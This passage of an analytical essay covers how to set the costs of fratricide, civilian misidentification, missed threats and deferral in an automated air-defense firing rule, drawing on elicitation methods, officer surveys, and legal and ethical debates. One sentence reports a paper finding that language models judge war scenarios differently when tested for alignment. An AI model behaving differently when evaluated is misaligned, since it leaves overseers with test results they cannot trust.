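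The gamble is hard to use when one outcome is much worse than the other. Scaling by headcount earlier gave a C_C of 14,500 for a full airliner, so a respondent weighing a certain missed drone against a chance of destroying that airliner would have to judge a probability of 0.14%. An interviewer can instead make the comparison in stages. Comparing a missed drone with a fratricide gives a probability of 20%, comparing a fratricide with the destruction of a civilian aircraft carrying ten people gives another 20%, and comparing that aircraft with the airliner gives 3.4%. Multiplying the three gives the same 0.14%, though errors in the stages also multiply.

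Asking the same person all three questions exposes contradictions. Someone whose ratio is 5 should give a firing threshold of 0.83, an answer of five drones and a gamble of 20%. Someone who says both "99% sure" and "five drones" has given two ratios that differ by a factor of about 20. The interviewer can then show them what each answer would lead to and let them revise one.

### Building a cost from its parts

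Commanders may find it easier to judge the separate consequences of a fratricide than the whole. Swing weighting asks how much each consequence contributes:

> A fratricide kills two crew members, destroys a $60 million jet, halts the day's mission and leads an ally to ground its aircraft for a month. If you could undo only one of these, which would it be? If undoing that one is worth 100 points, how many points is undoing each of the others worth?

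Suppose the commander gives 100 points to the deaths, 40 to the mission, 40 to the alliance and 20 to the jet. Halving these makes them add up to the invented C_F of 100. The same points can then score a missed drone:

| Consequence | Points in a fratricide | Expected harm from a missed drone | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 50 | 0.4 deaths | 10 |
| Equipment | 10 | $30 million | 5 |
| Mission | 20 | A quarter of the disruption | 5 |
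| Alliance | 20 | None | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 20 |

Each weight applies to a specific change, or swing, such as from two deaths to none. A commander can't usefully say whether lives are more important than equipment without knowing how many lives and how much equipment. Some people nevertheless give almost the same weight whatever the quantity, which is called scope neglect. To test for it, an interviewer can repeat the question with four deaths instead of two. If the weight on deaths barely changes, the commander is probably responding to the idea of deaths rather than the number.

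The points also imply a price for a life. Here two deaths count as much as five $60 million jets, or $150 million per death. Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, use a common estimate of $7.5 million for the value of a statistical life, the amount economists consider worth spending to prevent one expected death. At that price, the jet would deserve four times as many points as its crew. The commander may have good reasons to reject that weighting, but should know about the twentyfold difference before choosing the weights.

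### Choosing between scenarios

People who can't put a number on a fratricide can often still say which of two outcomes they prefer:

> Over a month, Rule A would lead to one fratricide and six missed drones. Rule B would lead to no fratricides and twelve missed drones. Which would you adopt?

Each respondent makes a series of these choices with different numbers, and an analyst finds the weights that best predict them. A common model gives each rule a score and assumes that the chance of choosing A over B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score A − score B)). If the best-fitting weights are −1.5 for a fratricide and −0.3 for a missed drone, Rule A scores −3.3 and Rule B −3.6, so the model predicts that respondents will choose A 57% of the time. The ratio of the weights, 5, is the estimate of C_F/C_M. Unlike the earlier questions, this method also shows how consistently people choose, because weights close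 to zero mean their choices are nearly random.

The number of questions grows quickly with the number of features varied. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) varied five features of a possible war, including civilian victims, military victims and the chance of success. Each feature had two levels, which gave 32 scenarios. Twenty language models judged every scenario ten times under each of two conditions, or 640 judgments per model. No commander would answer that many questions, so studies of officers ask fewer questions of more people. Language models would be a poor replacement for the officers, since their answers reflect how the models themselves weigh these features, which, according to the paper, changes when they are tested for alignment.

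*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) is the closest study of senior officers. In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges each rated their trust in a new AI-enabled military technology in nine scenarios from an imaginary war. The scenarios randomly varied nine features, such as the technology's precision, its autonomy, and the numbers of civilians killed and soldiers saved. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest level of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with two deaths or fewer. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with a mix of human and machine control, and maximum precision raised it by 0.11 compared with moderate precision. One officer volunteered that he or she would accept civilian casualties if the technology saved at least as many American soldiers.

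These figures can't be used directly as costs because they measure trust. Average trust at the highest level of civilian deaths was still 0.47, close to the middle of the scale. A scale that stops at zero makes it hard to express that 200 deaths are a hundred times as bad as two. An experiment designed for an abstention rule would do better to show officers the expected number of each error under each rule and have them choose between the rules.

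### Inferring costs from past decisions

Analysts can also infer the cost ratio from commanders' past decisions instead of asking them questions. A decision to fire implies that C_F/C_M was at most the odds that the contact was hostile, and a decision to hold fire implies that it was at least those odds. If a commander who could not defer to anyone fired at a probability of 0.90 and held fire at 0.80, the ratio lies between 4 and 9.

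Standing rules give similar limits. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989), aircraft had for years been required to prove themselves friendly, and one that failed would almost certainly be judged hostile and engaged. Firing on the silent contact in the battery example implies a ratio of at most 10 if friendly and hostile aircraft are equally common, and at most 1.1 if friendly ones outnumber hostile ones 9 to 1. But whoever wrote the rule may have expected friendly pilots to have several ways of proving themselves, in which case silence on all of them would be much stronger evidence than one unanswered query.

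#### What the Army paid to save a life

Spending decisions are another record of how a military values its people. Rohlfs and Sullivan studied the US Army's replacement of light vehicles, at about $50,000 each, with better-protected ones at $170,000, and later with a third type at $600,000. They compared monthly deaths in units that received the vehicles at different times. In infantry units, the first replacement cost between $1.1 million and $24.6 million per life saved, depending on the statistical model, and their preferred estimates were below $7.5 million. The second replacement did not appreciably reduce deaths, though the vehicles had cost $35 billion in three years.

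The buyers did not have these estimates and may have expected the third vehicle to save many more people. They may also have wanted other benefits, such as more successful missions, so the purchase does not show that the Army placed an almost unlimited value on the lives the vehicle might save. The estimates are also disputed. Gayl (2013), in *Incomplete Rohlfs–Sullivan Analysis of the Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles*, objected that the analysis did not appear to consider what had caused the deaths or compare how well the vehicles survived attacks. Rohlfs and Sullivan replied that they had measured each unit's total casualties and that their results held up under many different sets of controls.

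*Reducing Risks in Wartime Through Capital-Labor Substitution* (Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner, 2015) applied the same idea to the Second World War. Divisions with more tanks cost more but exposed fewer soldiers, so the extra cost per life saved shows the trade-off planners were making. In 2009 dollars, that cost was between zero and $0.5 million for infantry and between $2 million and $6 million for armored troops. The paper makes clear that these amounts are the values planners placed on soldiers' lives only if the government acted as though it was balancing costs against benefits. Planners seem unlikely to have valued a tank crewman's life at least four times as highly as an infantryman's. More probably, they didn't know the trade-off they were making or had other reasons for the mix of divisions.

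Past decisions reveal costs only when the people making them knew roughly what the consequences would be. If a commander fired at a contact believing it was 99% likely to be hostile, when it was only 70% likely, the decision reflects a misjudged probability rather than a low C_F.

### Measuring the cost of deferral

Asking a commander "How bad is a deferral?" would invite a guess about the length of the delay and the operator's error rate, which others can measure for the given crew and weapon. The only value judgments in the deferral cost d are C_F, C_C and C_M, which the earlier questions already cover.

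The questions about delay go to the people who run the system:

> After a request appears on your screen, how soon do you answer half the time? How soon do you answer nine times in ten? If the order to fire came after 60, 90 or 120 seconds, how many shots would the battery have left?

Exercise logs are a better source than memory for the first two, and the third can be calculated from the speeds of the interceptor and the contact. In the earlier missile example, deferring cost 2, 5.9 or 16.7, depending on whether the answer left time for two shots, one or none. If 60%, 25% and 15% of the logged answers came in those three periods, the average cost of deferring would be just over 5. Firing immediately has an expected loss of 8, so deferring would be worthwhile.

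That result assumes the operator misidentifies 8% of contacts. The experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) could be adapted to measure the real rate. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets sorted pictures of aircraft into friendly and enemy by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. In practice rounds with clear pictures and no time limit, they were right 77% of the time, compared with 52% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The main rounds allowed only seven or ten seconds and hid some of the features. Trained missile operators with full sensors should do better than the cadets. But if they too were wrong 23% of the time, the average cost of deferring would rise to about 8.6, and the system should fire without asking.

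An exercise also has to count errors separately for each kind of contact. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian trainee officers watch short videos through the sights of a simulated remote gun in 2024 and decide whether to shoot. In one set, a person approached carrying either a rifle or a camera. For the sharper video, and averaging over the other features, the fitted model implies that participants decided correctly about 93% of the time for the rifle but only 29% for the camera. In a second set, with a gun or a phone, they were right about 95% of the time in both cases. In the missile example, an operator with the first set's error rates would add about 7 to the cost of deferring on the contact, instead of 2, nearly all of it from firing on friends and civilians.

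The exercise should use the real display, because the system's advice may sway operators who see it. In the Australian experiment, labels imitating those of a recognition system made no significant difference, perhaps because participants knew the labels could be wrong. The West Point cadets changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from an adviser described as extensively tested, and after 4.6% of those from one described as still in testing. Operators' error rate without the system's advice could be higher or lower than their error rate with it.

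### How well the answers agree

Measurement can determine much of d, but C_F, C_C and C_M still depend on judgments about deaths in war, which differ widely. The best evidence comes from an experiment by the philosopher Daniel Statman, the political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues on proportionality, the legal rule that an attack must not cause civilian harm excessive compared with its military advantage. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academic experts in the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens.

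The resulting paper, *Unreliable Protection* (2020), found that experts and officers responded sensibly to the facts that should matter, and did so better than laypeople. But neither the experts nor the officers came close to agreeing on how many civilian deaths were acceptable. Israeli officers tolerated fewer than American officers did. Sulitzeanu-Kenan had hoped that experts could say how many civilian deaths a given military value would justify, but concluded that "nobody can actually say what this number should be". Some of the team later argued in *In Bello Proportionality* that the disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance.

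The pattern in these answers probably carries over to C_C, but the numbers don't, because the scenarios concerned deaths that an attacker foresees and C_C is the cost of a mistake. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an earlier experiment by Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon with 331 legal experts, also found that judgments about targeted killings responded to relevant facts. A commander's answers are therefore likely to move in the right direction when a scenario changes, such as when an airliner replaces a light aircraft, even if another commander would start from a very different number.

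Giving people more information may not remove the differences between their answers. *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (Petrova, March 2026) describes six studies with thousands of Israelis and Americans. Participants stated the largest number of unintended civilian deaths they would accept in an attack on an enemy headquarters. People on the right consistently gave higher numbers than people on the left, even when the countries were fictional. Telling participants what others in their political group thought changed their beliefs about the group but not their own answers.

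Answers also depend on the respondent's occupation. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* describes a dilemma in which a commander must decide whether to let civilians who are fleeing shelling enter a military camp. Civilian participants split about evenly, while about 80% of military participants refused entry. The choice of panel therefore influences the costs.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of panel. *What I don't know can hurt you* (Danielson, Conway and Vonasch, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,204 people, who were asked whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous target if doing so would also kill a bystander. More than twice as many people approved when the bystander was unidentified as when the bystander was known to be an innocent civilian. Some of that gap may be reasonable, since an unidentified person might be a combatant.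 But a question about C_C should say that the aircraft is civilian and how many people are on board. If it leaves the aircraft's identity uncertain, that doubt enters the rule twice, once in the posterior probability and once in a lower cost.

Individuals answer more consistently than groups. Lushenko showed officers the same scenario before and after nine others, and their answers agreed 87% of the time. This suggests that they weren't answering carelessly, but the repeat came only minutes later and tested their ratings of trust. Nobody has shown that a commander who says "99%" in an office would give the same answer at sea a few months later.

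Interviewers can reduce some of these problems by asking for ranges. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) used a survey to study how far the deaths recorded in a conflict database might be from the truth. The survey asked for intervals instead of exact values, after 15 of the people who compile the database had discussed the concepts and tried it out in a workshop. Kerns' spreadsheet has users enter a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value for the number of targets of each type. Commanders could do the same for C_F/C_M, and a wide range would be more informative than a precise number they didn't believe.

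### When the answers conflict

Suppose one commander still says 95% and another 99%, so that C_F/C_M is between 19 and 99. Averaging won't settle the disagreement, because the result depends on whether the thresholds or the ratios are averaged. The midpoint of the two thresholds is 97%, which implies a ratio of about 32, while the midpoint of the two ratios is 59. An analyst can instead run the rule at both ends of the range and see which contacts it treats differently.

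Keep C_M at 20 and d at 10, so that C_F runs from 380 to 1,980. The limit for holding fire stays at 0.50, because C_F does not appear in it. The limit for engaging goes from 0.974 to 0.995. Only contacts between those two figures are in dispute. With Ralston's four sources and equal numbers of friendly and hostile aircraft, the 54 combinations of reports divide as follows:

| Likelihood ratio | Combinations | At 19 to 1 | At 99 to 1 |
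|---|---|---|---|
| 202.5 or more | 2 | Engage | Engage |
| 40.5 to 54 | 3 | Engage | Defer |
| Above 1, up to 36.8 | 18 | Defer | Defer |
| 1 or less | 31 | Hold fire | Hold fire |

The commanders need to discuss only three combinations. In all three, the aircraft does not answer the transponder query, and no source reports it as friendly. Out of 1,000 contacts, about 80 would fit, roughly 78 of them hostile and two friendly. The analyst can go back with a much more concrete question:

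> Firing on these 80 contacts without asking an operator would engage 78 attackers immediately and put two friendly aircraft under fire. Would you rather send all 80 to the operator?

The disagreement is also narrower than it first appeared, because a commander who says 30 and one who says 99 would get the same rule. The system engages on all three combinations if the ratio is below about 21, and on none if it is above 27.5. If friendly aircraft outnumber hostile ones 9 to 1, the strongest evidence these sensors can produce gives a probability of only 0.968. The system would then not fire without asking at either end of the range, and no contact would need further discussion.

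This calculation keeps d at 10 while C_F rises, which is justified only if operators never fire on friends. If they do so 5% of the time, deferring on a friendly contact costs 19 at one end of the range and 99 at the other. When the earlier cost of 15 for deferring on a hostile contact is also included, 13 combinations change treatment instead of three. Four switch between engaging and deferring, and nine between deferring and holding fire. At 99 to 1, the system would hold fire on contacts up to 95% likely to be hostile, because the operator might fire on a friend if it deferred. The commander who said "99%" might accept that, ask for better-trained operators, or decide that 99% was too high.

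## Why the costs are value judgments

Two commanders can agree on every fact about a missed drone and still give it different costs. The earlier swing-weighting example put the cost at 20, half of it for an estimated 0.4 deaths at 25 points each. Attack records or blast models could show that 0.4 was too low, but the 25 points per death are a value judgment that no data could show to be too low.

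All four costs divide this way:

| Cost | What can be estimated | What has to be judged |
|---|---|---|
| Fratricide, C_F | The chance that the shot hits, the chance that the crew survive, the price of a new aircraft | How much a death counts against a lost jet or an ally's trust |
| Civilian misidentification, C_C | The number of people on board, the likely diplomatic response | How much a foreign passenger's death counts against a soldier's |
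| Missed threat, C_M | The leak probability, the casualties if the weapon gets through | How much deaths at the target count against deaths in the air |
| Deferral, d | Response times, the operator's error rates | Nothing new, but it includes the judgments in the other three |

The U.S. Department of Defense has a five-level method for predicting harm to civilians from a strike, which ends in an estimate of casualties. An analyst who works through all five levels might tell a commander that six bystanders will probably die, but someone still has to decide whether six is too many.

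### Own soldiers and foreign civilians

In 2005, the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and Major General Amos Yadlin proposed a code of military ethics that ranks the lives a state must protect. The state's own civilians come first, along with anyone else under its effective control. Its soldiers come next, and civilians outside its control come last. Soldiers fighting among civilians outside the state's control should try to limit the harm they do, but not by taking extra risks. *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels* (Bohrer and Osiel, 2013) reports that critics accused the Israeli army of unofficially following the code in Gaza in 2008–2009.

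The ranking comes from what a state owes a citizen in uniform. Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, argue that a soldier is entitled to ask what justifies each risk, and that the state must have a compelling answer. Defending the country is a compelling answer, but separating terrorists from their neighbors in territory the state doesn't control is not, because the terrorists created that danger by hiding there. Kasher and Yadlin deny that their position amounts to "zero risk", since ground combat is always dangerous, and they also require the army to warn civilians before it attacks.

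The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer reply that it matters whether people are fighting, not whose citizens they are. Soldiers have weapons and training, so they should not shift danger onto people who have neither. But soldiers need not take suicidal risks or ones that would make the mission impossibly difficult. The philosophers imagine four versions of a case in which Hezbollah has captured an Israeli kibbutz. The hostages are Israelis, American supporters of Israel, American protesters against it, or Lebanese villagers brought in as shields. Margalit and Walzer argue that the soldiers retaking the kibbutz should accept the same risks in all four cases.

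Rocker (2009), in *Bombing civilians*, quotes Margalit and Walzer's rule that an army should take the same care around the enemy's civilians as around its own. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* calls this the as-if thesis. It covers only harm that the army itself causes. In reply to letters from Avineri, Sternhell and colleagues, Margalit and Walzer agreed that a state owes its citizens many things, such as health care, that it doesn't owe foreigners.

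A third position is that all lives count equally. Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, compares two tactics by dividing the extra risk that one of them puts on civilians by the risk it spares soldiers. Luban rules out a tactic if this risk transfer ratio is above 1, because soldiers would be protecting themselves by putting a larger risk on somebody else. Luban adds that the military's code of honor may require soldiers to accept more risk than they spare civilians.

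#### The ratios each position permits

All of them were writing about civilians near a real enemy target, not about mistaken identity, and none gives a value for C_C/C_F. Their positions still limit it. Suppose C_F = 100 represents the deaths of a two-person crew, and count only deaths:

| Position on civilians outside the state's control | One civilian life, in soldiers' lives | C_C, two people on board | C_C, 290 people on board |
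|---|---|---|---|
| Kasher and Yadlin | Below 1 | Below 100 | Below 14,500 |
| Luban | 1 or more | 100 or more | 14,500 or more |
| Margalit and Walzer | Above 1 | Above 100 | Above 14,500 |

For civilians under the state's control, Kasher and Yadlin would move to the bottom row.

The dispute matters most for small aircraft. In the earlier example of a contact with a 5% chance of being civilian, the system deferred instead of firing once C_C passed 140. For an aircraft with two people on board, only someone who counts a civilian's life as more than 1.4 soldiers' lives would set C_C that high. For a full airliner, anyone who counts a foreign civilian's life as more than about 1% of a soldier's would do so. People who disagree about the ranking can therefore still agree that the system should defer when the contact might be a full airliner.

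Comparing C_C with C_F also leaves out half of the dispute, because raising either one makes the system less likely to fire. The passengers' safety competes with that of the soldiers a missed threat would hit, whose deaths belong in C_M. Suppose a crew must decide at once about a contact that is 92% likely to be a hostile drone and 8% likely to be a civilian aircraft, and that a missed drone kills 0.4 soldiers on average. Firing saves an average of 0.92 × 0.4, or about 0.37, soldiers and kills an average of 0.08 civilians for each person the aircraft would carry. Luban's limit would allow the shot if the aircraft carried four people, but not five.

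Luban's own example shows how easy it is to leave the prior odds out of such a calculation. In the First World War, the British soldier Frank Richards had to throw grenades into French cellars where German soldiers might be hiding, and he shouted a warning first in case there were civilians inside. Luban supposes that the warning gives Richards a 50% chance of injury if Germans are there, and that a grenade thrown without a warning is certain to hurt any civilian inside. If one occupied cellar in ten holds Germans, Richards's risk is 5%, and Luban gives the ratio of the civilians' risk to his as 20 to 1.

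That calculation weights Richards's risk by the chance of finding Germans but doesn't weight the civilians' risk by the chance of finding civilians. Weighting both, with one person per cellar, gives 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18 to 1, which hardly changes the result. But if nine cellars in ten held Germans, Luban's method would give 2.2 to 1 and the weighted one 0.22 to 1. Richards would then have to give a warning before throwing the grenade under Luban's method, but not under the weighted one.

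#### Testing the arguments

The argument from effective control produces odd results in air defense. Flight 752 was over Iran when an Iranian crew shot it down, so Kasher and Yadlin's ranking would put its passengers, including the foreigners, above Iranian soldiers. Flight 655 was outside American control, so the same ranking would put its passengers below the crew of the Vincennes. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books in June 2009, Margalit and Walzer objected that an attacking force never controls the ground it is attacking, or it would have no need to attack. It does control the risk it imposes on others. Control over that risk seems the better test for a missile crew, which controls its own launcher wherever the airliner is.

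The argument that terrorists are to blame for the danger is also weak here, because nobody puts passengers on a scheduled flight to shield a missile. It has more force if an attacker flies drones along an airline route or imitates a civil transponder. Even then, as Walzer points out in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin* (2016), primary responsibility is not the same as full responsibility.

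Kasher and Yadlin's strongest point is the soldier's question. Walzer accepts that governments owe soldiers an answer, and says that one reason they can give is avoiding the deaths of innocent people. That is a reason to accept some risk, but it doesn't settle how much. A letter writer later argued in The New York Review of Books that Israeli conscripts, unlike professional soldiers, never took on the danger as part of a job. Abbate (2014) denies that even American soldiers have a duty to take extra risks, arguing that it conflicts with their duties of obedience and their obligations to their comrades and their state. If consent mattered, C_M would be higher for a base full of conscripts than for one full of volunteers. Kasher and Yadlin don't go that far, because they think volunteers are owed a justification too.

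Part of the disagreement is factual. Kasher and Yadlin list dangers that soldiers face and civilians mostly don't, such as mines and deliberate enemy fire. Walzer answers with death tolls from wars from Korea to Gaza. According to Luban, NATO had no combat deaths in the Kosovo war, while its air strikes killed more than a thousand civilians. The philosopher Jeff McMahan notes that only ten Israeli soldiers died in the 2008–2009 Gaza operation, four of them from friendly fire. Calculating Luban's ratio requires knowing how many more soldiers would have died under more careful tactics, but these totals only count deaths under the tactics the armies chose.

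Luban also argues that soldiers under fire have a natural reason to prefer their own lives, but that an officer writing rules of engagement at headquarters doesn't share that reason and has time to think. An abstention rule is written at a desk too, so its author can't claim the allowance we might make for a frightened missile crew.

A narrower dispute concerns what belongs in C_F. Luban calls it double counting to value a soldier both as a human being and as a military asset. Bohrer and Osiel disagree, asking whether a state must let an enemy assassinate its chief of staff whenever preventing it would kill two foreign civilians. The swing-weighting example counted both, with 50 points for the crew's deaths and 20 for the disrupted mission. These seem to be separate losses, since a crew that ejects safely but can't fly for a month disrupts the mission without any loss of life. But with the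 extra points, if two civilian deaths also score 50 and nothing else about them counts, C_C is half of C_F, even though every life has the same weight.

### What the law requires

The most detailed treaty rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which dates from 1977. More than 170 states have joined it, including Britain, Canada and Kuwait. The United States, Israel and Iran have not. Custom binds them to the basic ban on attacking civilians anyway. Four of the Protocol's rules bear on C_C:

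- **Distinction.** Forces may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives (Article 48).
- **Doubt.** If it is doubtful whether a person is a civilian, forces must treat that person as one (Article 50). Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.
- **Precautions.** Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that minimize incidental harm to civilians (Article 57).
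- **Proportionality.** The rule against excessive civilian harm, mentioned earlier, compares the expected harm with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (Article 51).

These rules mainly protect civilians on land. Article 49 does not change other law on combat at sea or in the air, and Article 57 requires only "all reasonable precautions" there. The detailed rules might therefore not apply to a missile fired at an airliner in flight, though the principle of distinction still does.

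#### Can C_C be finite?

The proportionality rule assumes that civilian lives have a finite weight. If the weight were infinite, any attack expected to kill even one civilian would be unlawful, and there would be nothing to compare. Israel's Supreme Court took this approach in a 2006 case, included in the ICRC's casebook, about strikes on terrorists that sometimes also kill bystanders. It neither banned nor approved such strikes in general, and required a judgment in each case. But the rule on doubt is closer to C_C, because C_C is the cost of a mistake rather than of foreseen harm.

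States don't read the rule on doubt literally. A literal reading would make C_C infinite, and a battery near an airway could never fire, because no sensor reduces the chance that a contact is civilian to exactly zero. When Britain joined the Protocol, it said that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the information, and that it does not override the duty to protect troops. The Pentagon used to deny that customary law contained any such presumption, but in 2023 it revised its law of war manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Both readings allow commanders to fire without being certain, so a finite C_C is not unlawful in itself.

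A large C_M can outweigh C_C. With no later defenses, the missile with the large warhead in an earlier table has a C_M of 800. If C_C is 100 and nobody is available to ask, the system should fire once the contact is more than 100 ÷ 900, or 11%, likely to be hostile. It could then fire at something with an almost 89% chance of being a civilian aircraft, which no reading of the presumption would permit. Raising C_C would raise the firing threshold, but a more destructive warhead, with a higher C_M, would lower it again.

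A designer can fix this by adding a cap, which applies whatever the costs are, on the probability that a contact is civilian. The Protocol gives no figure for this cap. It need not cover friendly aircraft, because the presumption protects civilians. A commander facing weapons of mass destruction could still accept more friendly fire, as American doctrine allows, without accepting an unlimited risk to airliners.

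The duty to take precautions also limits how the system may use d. Under Chow's rule, the system skips the operator whenever the cost of deferring exceeds the cost of firing. The legal test is whether a check is feasible, which it can be even if it puts the defenders at some risk, though how much risk is unclear. *Force Protection and Constant Care in the Laws of War* points out that commanders are told to minimize both the danger to their own forces and the harm to civilians, which is logically impossible when reducing one increases the other. Luban finds that the law doesn't specify how much risk soldiers must accept. He also finds nothing in it that distinguishes between civilians by nationality, so Kasher and Yadlin's lower weight for some foreigners has to rest on their moral argument alone.

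### The casualty cut-off value

The United States once used a related official number, the noncombatant and civilian casualty cut-off value. It was the largest number of possible civilian casualties that a particular decision maker had the authority to accept in one strike (Adams, 2017). It worked much like a limit for deferring, because that officer could not approve a strike above it. A strike below it still had to be proportionate.

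These values became common in the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria under President Obama. According to Defense Daily, the targeting process was also supposed to account for the target's value, how densely built the area was, and which buildings stood nearby.

Adams, an American major, criticizes the targeting method as rigid and lists the cut-off value among its "procedural hurdles". The opposite worry is that officers will treat the number as an allowance. If the cut-off were ten, for example, a strike expected to kill nine people could look acceptable even if the target was minor. Because the cut-off applies to each strike separately, a hundred strikes could also stay within it and together kill hundreds.

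For an abstention rule, the value has a more basic gap, because it counts only the casualties that planners foresee. If they mistake a family's car for a fighter's and see nobody else on the road, the expected number of civilian casualties is zero, and the strike passes. The count also depends on whom planners include. Adams's main argument is that wounded enemy fighters are not noncombatants and that the law doesn't protect them from incidental harm. A planner who accepted this would leave them out, which would lower the count for the same strike.

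The Pentagon removed the values from its doctrine in 2018, and few people noticed. In June 2021, Defense Daily reported that it was still unclear whether officials would restore them or adopt a test without numbers. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced a decision to restore them since.

Walzer told Haaretz (2026) that armies tend to set a ratio for justified casualties and that, according to press reports, Israel had loosened its own in the latest Gaza war. It seemed to him that nobody had weighed the casualties at all during the later bombing. A written figure is too easy to change, but a court or a journalist can later ask who changed it.

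### The objection to pricing lives

Many people would object to setting these costs at all. Luban borrows Kant's phrase that human beings have "a dignity not a price", and a table that makes an airliner worth 145 fighter crews does appear to put a price on people.

Any threshold for firing implies a ratio between the costs of different errors, as the earlier calculations for error caps showed. The usual reply to commanders who refuse to name a ratio is that they have still chosen one, without having to defend it. But the fact that a rule implies a ratio does not by itself show that the person who wrote the rule chose that ratio.

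Two commanders who can't defer may follow different rules and initially make the same decisions. One sets C_C at 100 and C_M at 20, so fires only if the chance that the contact is civilian is at most one in six. The other has no cost table and refuses to impose a risk above one in six on civilians. Then the ship's other defenses fail, the threat becomes more dangerous, and C_M rises to 800. The first commander will now fire at contacts that are up to 89% likely to be civilian, while the second still stops at one in six. An analyst inferring costs from the second commander's decisions would find that C_C had jumped from 100 to 4,000, although the commander's view of civilians had not changed.

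Trading lives and acting under a constraint therefore lead to different behavior. The second commander follows a limit instead of weighing lives against each other. But the limit is still a number, and choosing one in six over one in twenty means accepting some danger to civilians in order to stop more attacks. The objection is a good reason to combine costs with a cap, as the rule on doubt also suggests, but not to leave the numbers out.

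Philosophers also disagree about whether to write numbers down. Walzer says soldiers should accept "some risk", and he thinks it would be presumptuous for academics in their offices to be more precise. In his view, officers in the field have to judge whether a risk is within an acceptable range. Kasher and Yadlin answer that a soldier's life should not depend on each commander's personal values, and that the state's answer must be "clear and precise". Walzer may well be right about people deciding on the spot, but software can't act on "some risk", so someone in an office has to supply a figure in advance. One can accept Kasher and Yadlin's demand for precision without accepting their ranking.

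People could treat a written C_C as a quota, as they might have treated the cut-off value. If a rule is expected to misidentify one civilian aircraft a year, a headquarters may not investigate the first one. The risk is smaller for a cost than for an allowance, because every misidentification, including the first, adds to the total cost. It would still be sensible to investigate each case as if the expected number had been zero.

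### Names for the errors

Some value judgments come from how aircraft are labelled. Ralston's method counted neutral aircraft as friends, which set C_C equal to C_F without anyone deciding that they should be equal. If the designers had given civilians their own row, they would have had to ask how many people might be on board.

On 6 December 2026, two days after the F-16 went down near Oman, the Pentagon said it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that there is "nothing 'friendly'" about it and that the military owes its people the most accurate terminology. *U.S. Military Reveals Humiliating Twist in F-16 Scare* (Verbalaitis, 2026) reports that Parnell also said the department had consulted the President. In *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down*, Frank (2026) questioned whether the change makes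 the language more precise or only presents such accidents differently.

Parnell has a point about the old term, which McMahan had also called bizarre, but the new one is not obviously more accurate. "Friendly fire" at least indicates that somebody fired, and at whom. The officials who publicly attributed the F-16's loss to incorrect targeting did not say whether anyone had used a weapon. The Pentagon defines the new term as the engagement of American or allied forces by "friendly units", but in ordinary English the term would describe the shootdown of flight 655 equally well. If record keepers used it that loosely, nobody could use the records to estimate C_F and C_C separately.

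It also puts the error in the wrong place. The Gettysburg's missile hit the aircraft its crew had aimed at. They had misidentified it.

Luban describes a similar problem in the debate about soldiers' risks. We can say that a crew that holds fire to protect a possible airliner bravely accepted extra danger, or that a crew that fires shifted its own danger onto passengers. Each description assumes a view of how much risk the crew should have taken. Calling d a "cost of deferral" likewise treats firing without asking as normal and asking as an added burden. Someone who thought that asking was the normal duty would instead speak of the risk imposed by not asking.

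### Who bears the costs and who sets them

*Whose Life Is Worth More?* argues that states develop a "death hierarchy" that ranks the value of the lives of their soldiers, their civilians and enemy noncombatants. When a state lowers the risk to one group, the risk to another changes. *Protecting civilians…or soldiers?* finds this trade-off in the American counterinsurgency in Iraq, where aggressive tactics made up for a shortage of soldiers and in many cases transferred risk to civilians. On that account, many of the deaths resulted from how policymakers had divided the risk rather than from the confusion of war.

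An abstention rule distributes risk in the same way. Setting C_F too low puts aircrews at greater risk, and setting C_M too low does the same to the people at the target, whether they are soldiers in a barracks or residents of a city. Both groups usually belong to the force that sets the costs, or to its allies. Their commanders know them and will have to explain their deaths. Operators are harmed differently when d is wrong, because a rule that sends them more contacts than they can judge also exposes them to blame.

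Passengers on foreign airliners have no such connection to the people who choose C_C. The surveys of officers and citizens described earlier did not include the people a mistake would kill. Allies have more influence, since the United States can negotiate with Kuwait over how Kuwaiti crews identify American jets. Canada, which lost citizens on flight 752, had no say in the firing rules around Tehran's airport.

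Civilians also haven't consented to the risk. Kasher and Yadlin insist that soldiers may ask their state what justifies a risk. The passengers on flight 752 had no way to ask, and nobody had told them that the missile crews near the airport were on their highest alert. A panel that sets C_C could include someone from a civil aviation authority to speak for passengers. That person might still represent the wrong country's travelers, because a battery's designers can't know whose airliners it will have to recognize.
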